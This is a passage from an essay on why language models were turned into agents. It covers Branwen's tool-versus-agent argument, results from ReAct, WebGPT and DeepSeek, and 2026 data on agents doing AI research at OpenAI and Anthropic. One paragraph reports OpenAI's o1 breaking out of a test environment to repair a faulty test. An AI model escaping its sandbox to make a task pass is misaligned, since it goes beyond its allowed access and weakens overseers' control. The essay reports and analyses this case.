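Branwen's essay also makes the technical claim that systems able to act will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. Branwen argues that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This holds only if the agent has learned when acting is useless, and Branwen accepts that learning this can require extra data and computing. ReAct is a small example of the difficulty, since its model did slightly worse on questions that required several facts when it could search as well as reason than when it could only reason.

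One argument for turning language models into agents is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the setting, somewhere between 0 and 1,000, at which a machine starts to overheat. If it can pick its own tests, it can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow the answer to a range of about 1. A system that learns from settings picked at random needs roughly 2,000 tests to narrow it that far on average. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human moves in Go and then became far stronger by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

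Later results with language models support part of the claim. Reinforcement learning added little at first, as in WebGPT. Learning from successful actions worked better in *ReAct*. Yao and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers, and it then beat every method that prompted a model nearly eight times its size. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much larger effect from rewarding a text-prediction model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

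Some of this gain may come from greater reliability rather than new ability. A model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts has about a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make that rare success common without teaching the model anything it couldn't already do. The difference hardly matters to a user who needs the answer once, and long tasks require reliability at each step.

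These three language-model experiments also began with a text predictor. Nakano and colleagues say that many of the abilities WebGPT needed, such as understanding what it read, came from GPT-3's original training. Branwen calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. The history of language models fits that description well, because they gained most of their knowledge by learning to predict text, and practice at acting then made it more dependable. Silver and Sutton's argument for an era of experience implies that models will learn a larger share of what they know by acting.

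The essay is less convincing where it uses "action" broadly enough to include attention, the method by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. In most language models, attention is trained on prediction errors like the rest of the network, and it affects nothing outside the network. If attention counts as acting, then GPT-3 was already benefiting from agency before anyone gave it a browser, and no comparison between tools and agents could test the essay's claim.

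### Agents in the laboratories that build them

Branwen expected agents to help design better AI, and the laboratories now measure this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, looks at the tasks that the company's own researchers hand to agents. The Rundown AI gives the estimated share that agents completed without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
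|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed the longer tasks more often than one might expect. If a task twice as long were two shorter ones in a row, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, agents would finish only 21 per cent of the longer tasks. Agents may be recovering from their mistakes, or researchers may be giving them only the long tasks they are suited to. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement could come from people learning what to delegate.

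Agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents managed 79 per cent of tasks checking on a model's training, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before September needed at least one human intervention.

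OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents valuable. The median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. But some complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

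There is some evidence that this work is speeding up AI as a whole. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from the public version.

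Market competition can give a laboratory a reason to want agents that do research, even if no one else would buy them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, such agents are valuable mainly because they lead to better products sooner.

### Whether, when and in what form

Demand for finished work best explains why companies build agents on such a scale, but it doesn't explain the first attempts. Those need little explanation, because connecting a model to a search engine was easy once it could follow written instructions. People tried it for different reasons. OpenAI wanted accurate answers, while Richards wanted a program that could work alone. Someone would probably have turned such models into agents however textbooks had defined intelligence.

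*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, takes the idea of inevitability further. It agrees that laboratories build agents because users want them, but adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. That shows initiative, but someone had already given o1 a task, the means to run commands, and the loop it ran in.

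The timing depended mainly on how capable the models were. Investors had backed software agents in the 1990s, and OpenAI had offered its agents a browser in 2016, but neither effort produced agents that people could rely on. The same designs became useful once models could read almost any text and made few enough mistakes to finish a long task. Revenue then helped pay for the computing that improved the models further, so from about 2025 technical progress and the market are hard to separate as causes.

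Language-model agents act by writing words and commands because their underlying models were trained to predict text. Coding agents came first because there was a market for them and software is easy to test. Earlier agent research supplied the notation for a policy, the reinforcement-learning algorithms and the designs for memory. The loop is weaker evidence that these agents inherited their design from that research, because anyone who wants a program to search, read the result and search again has to write one. AutoGPT needed such a loop too, and it would have worked the same way if Richards had never seen the definition of a policy.
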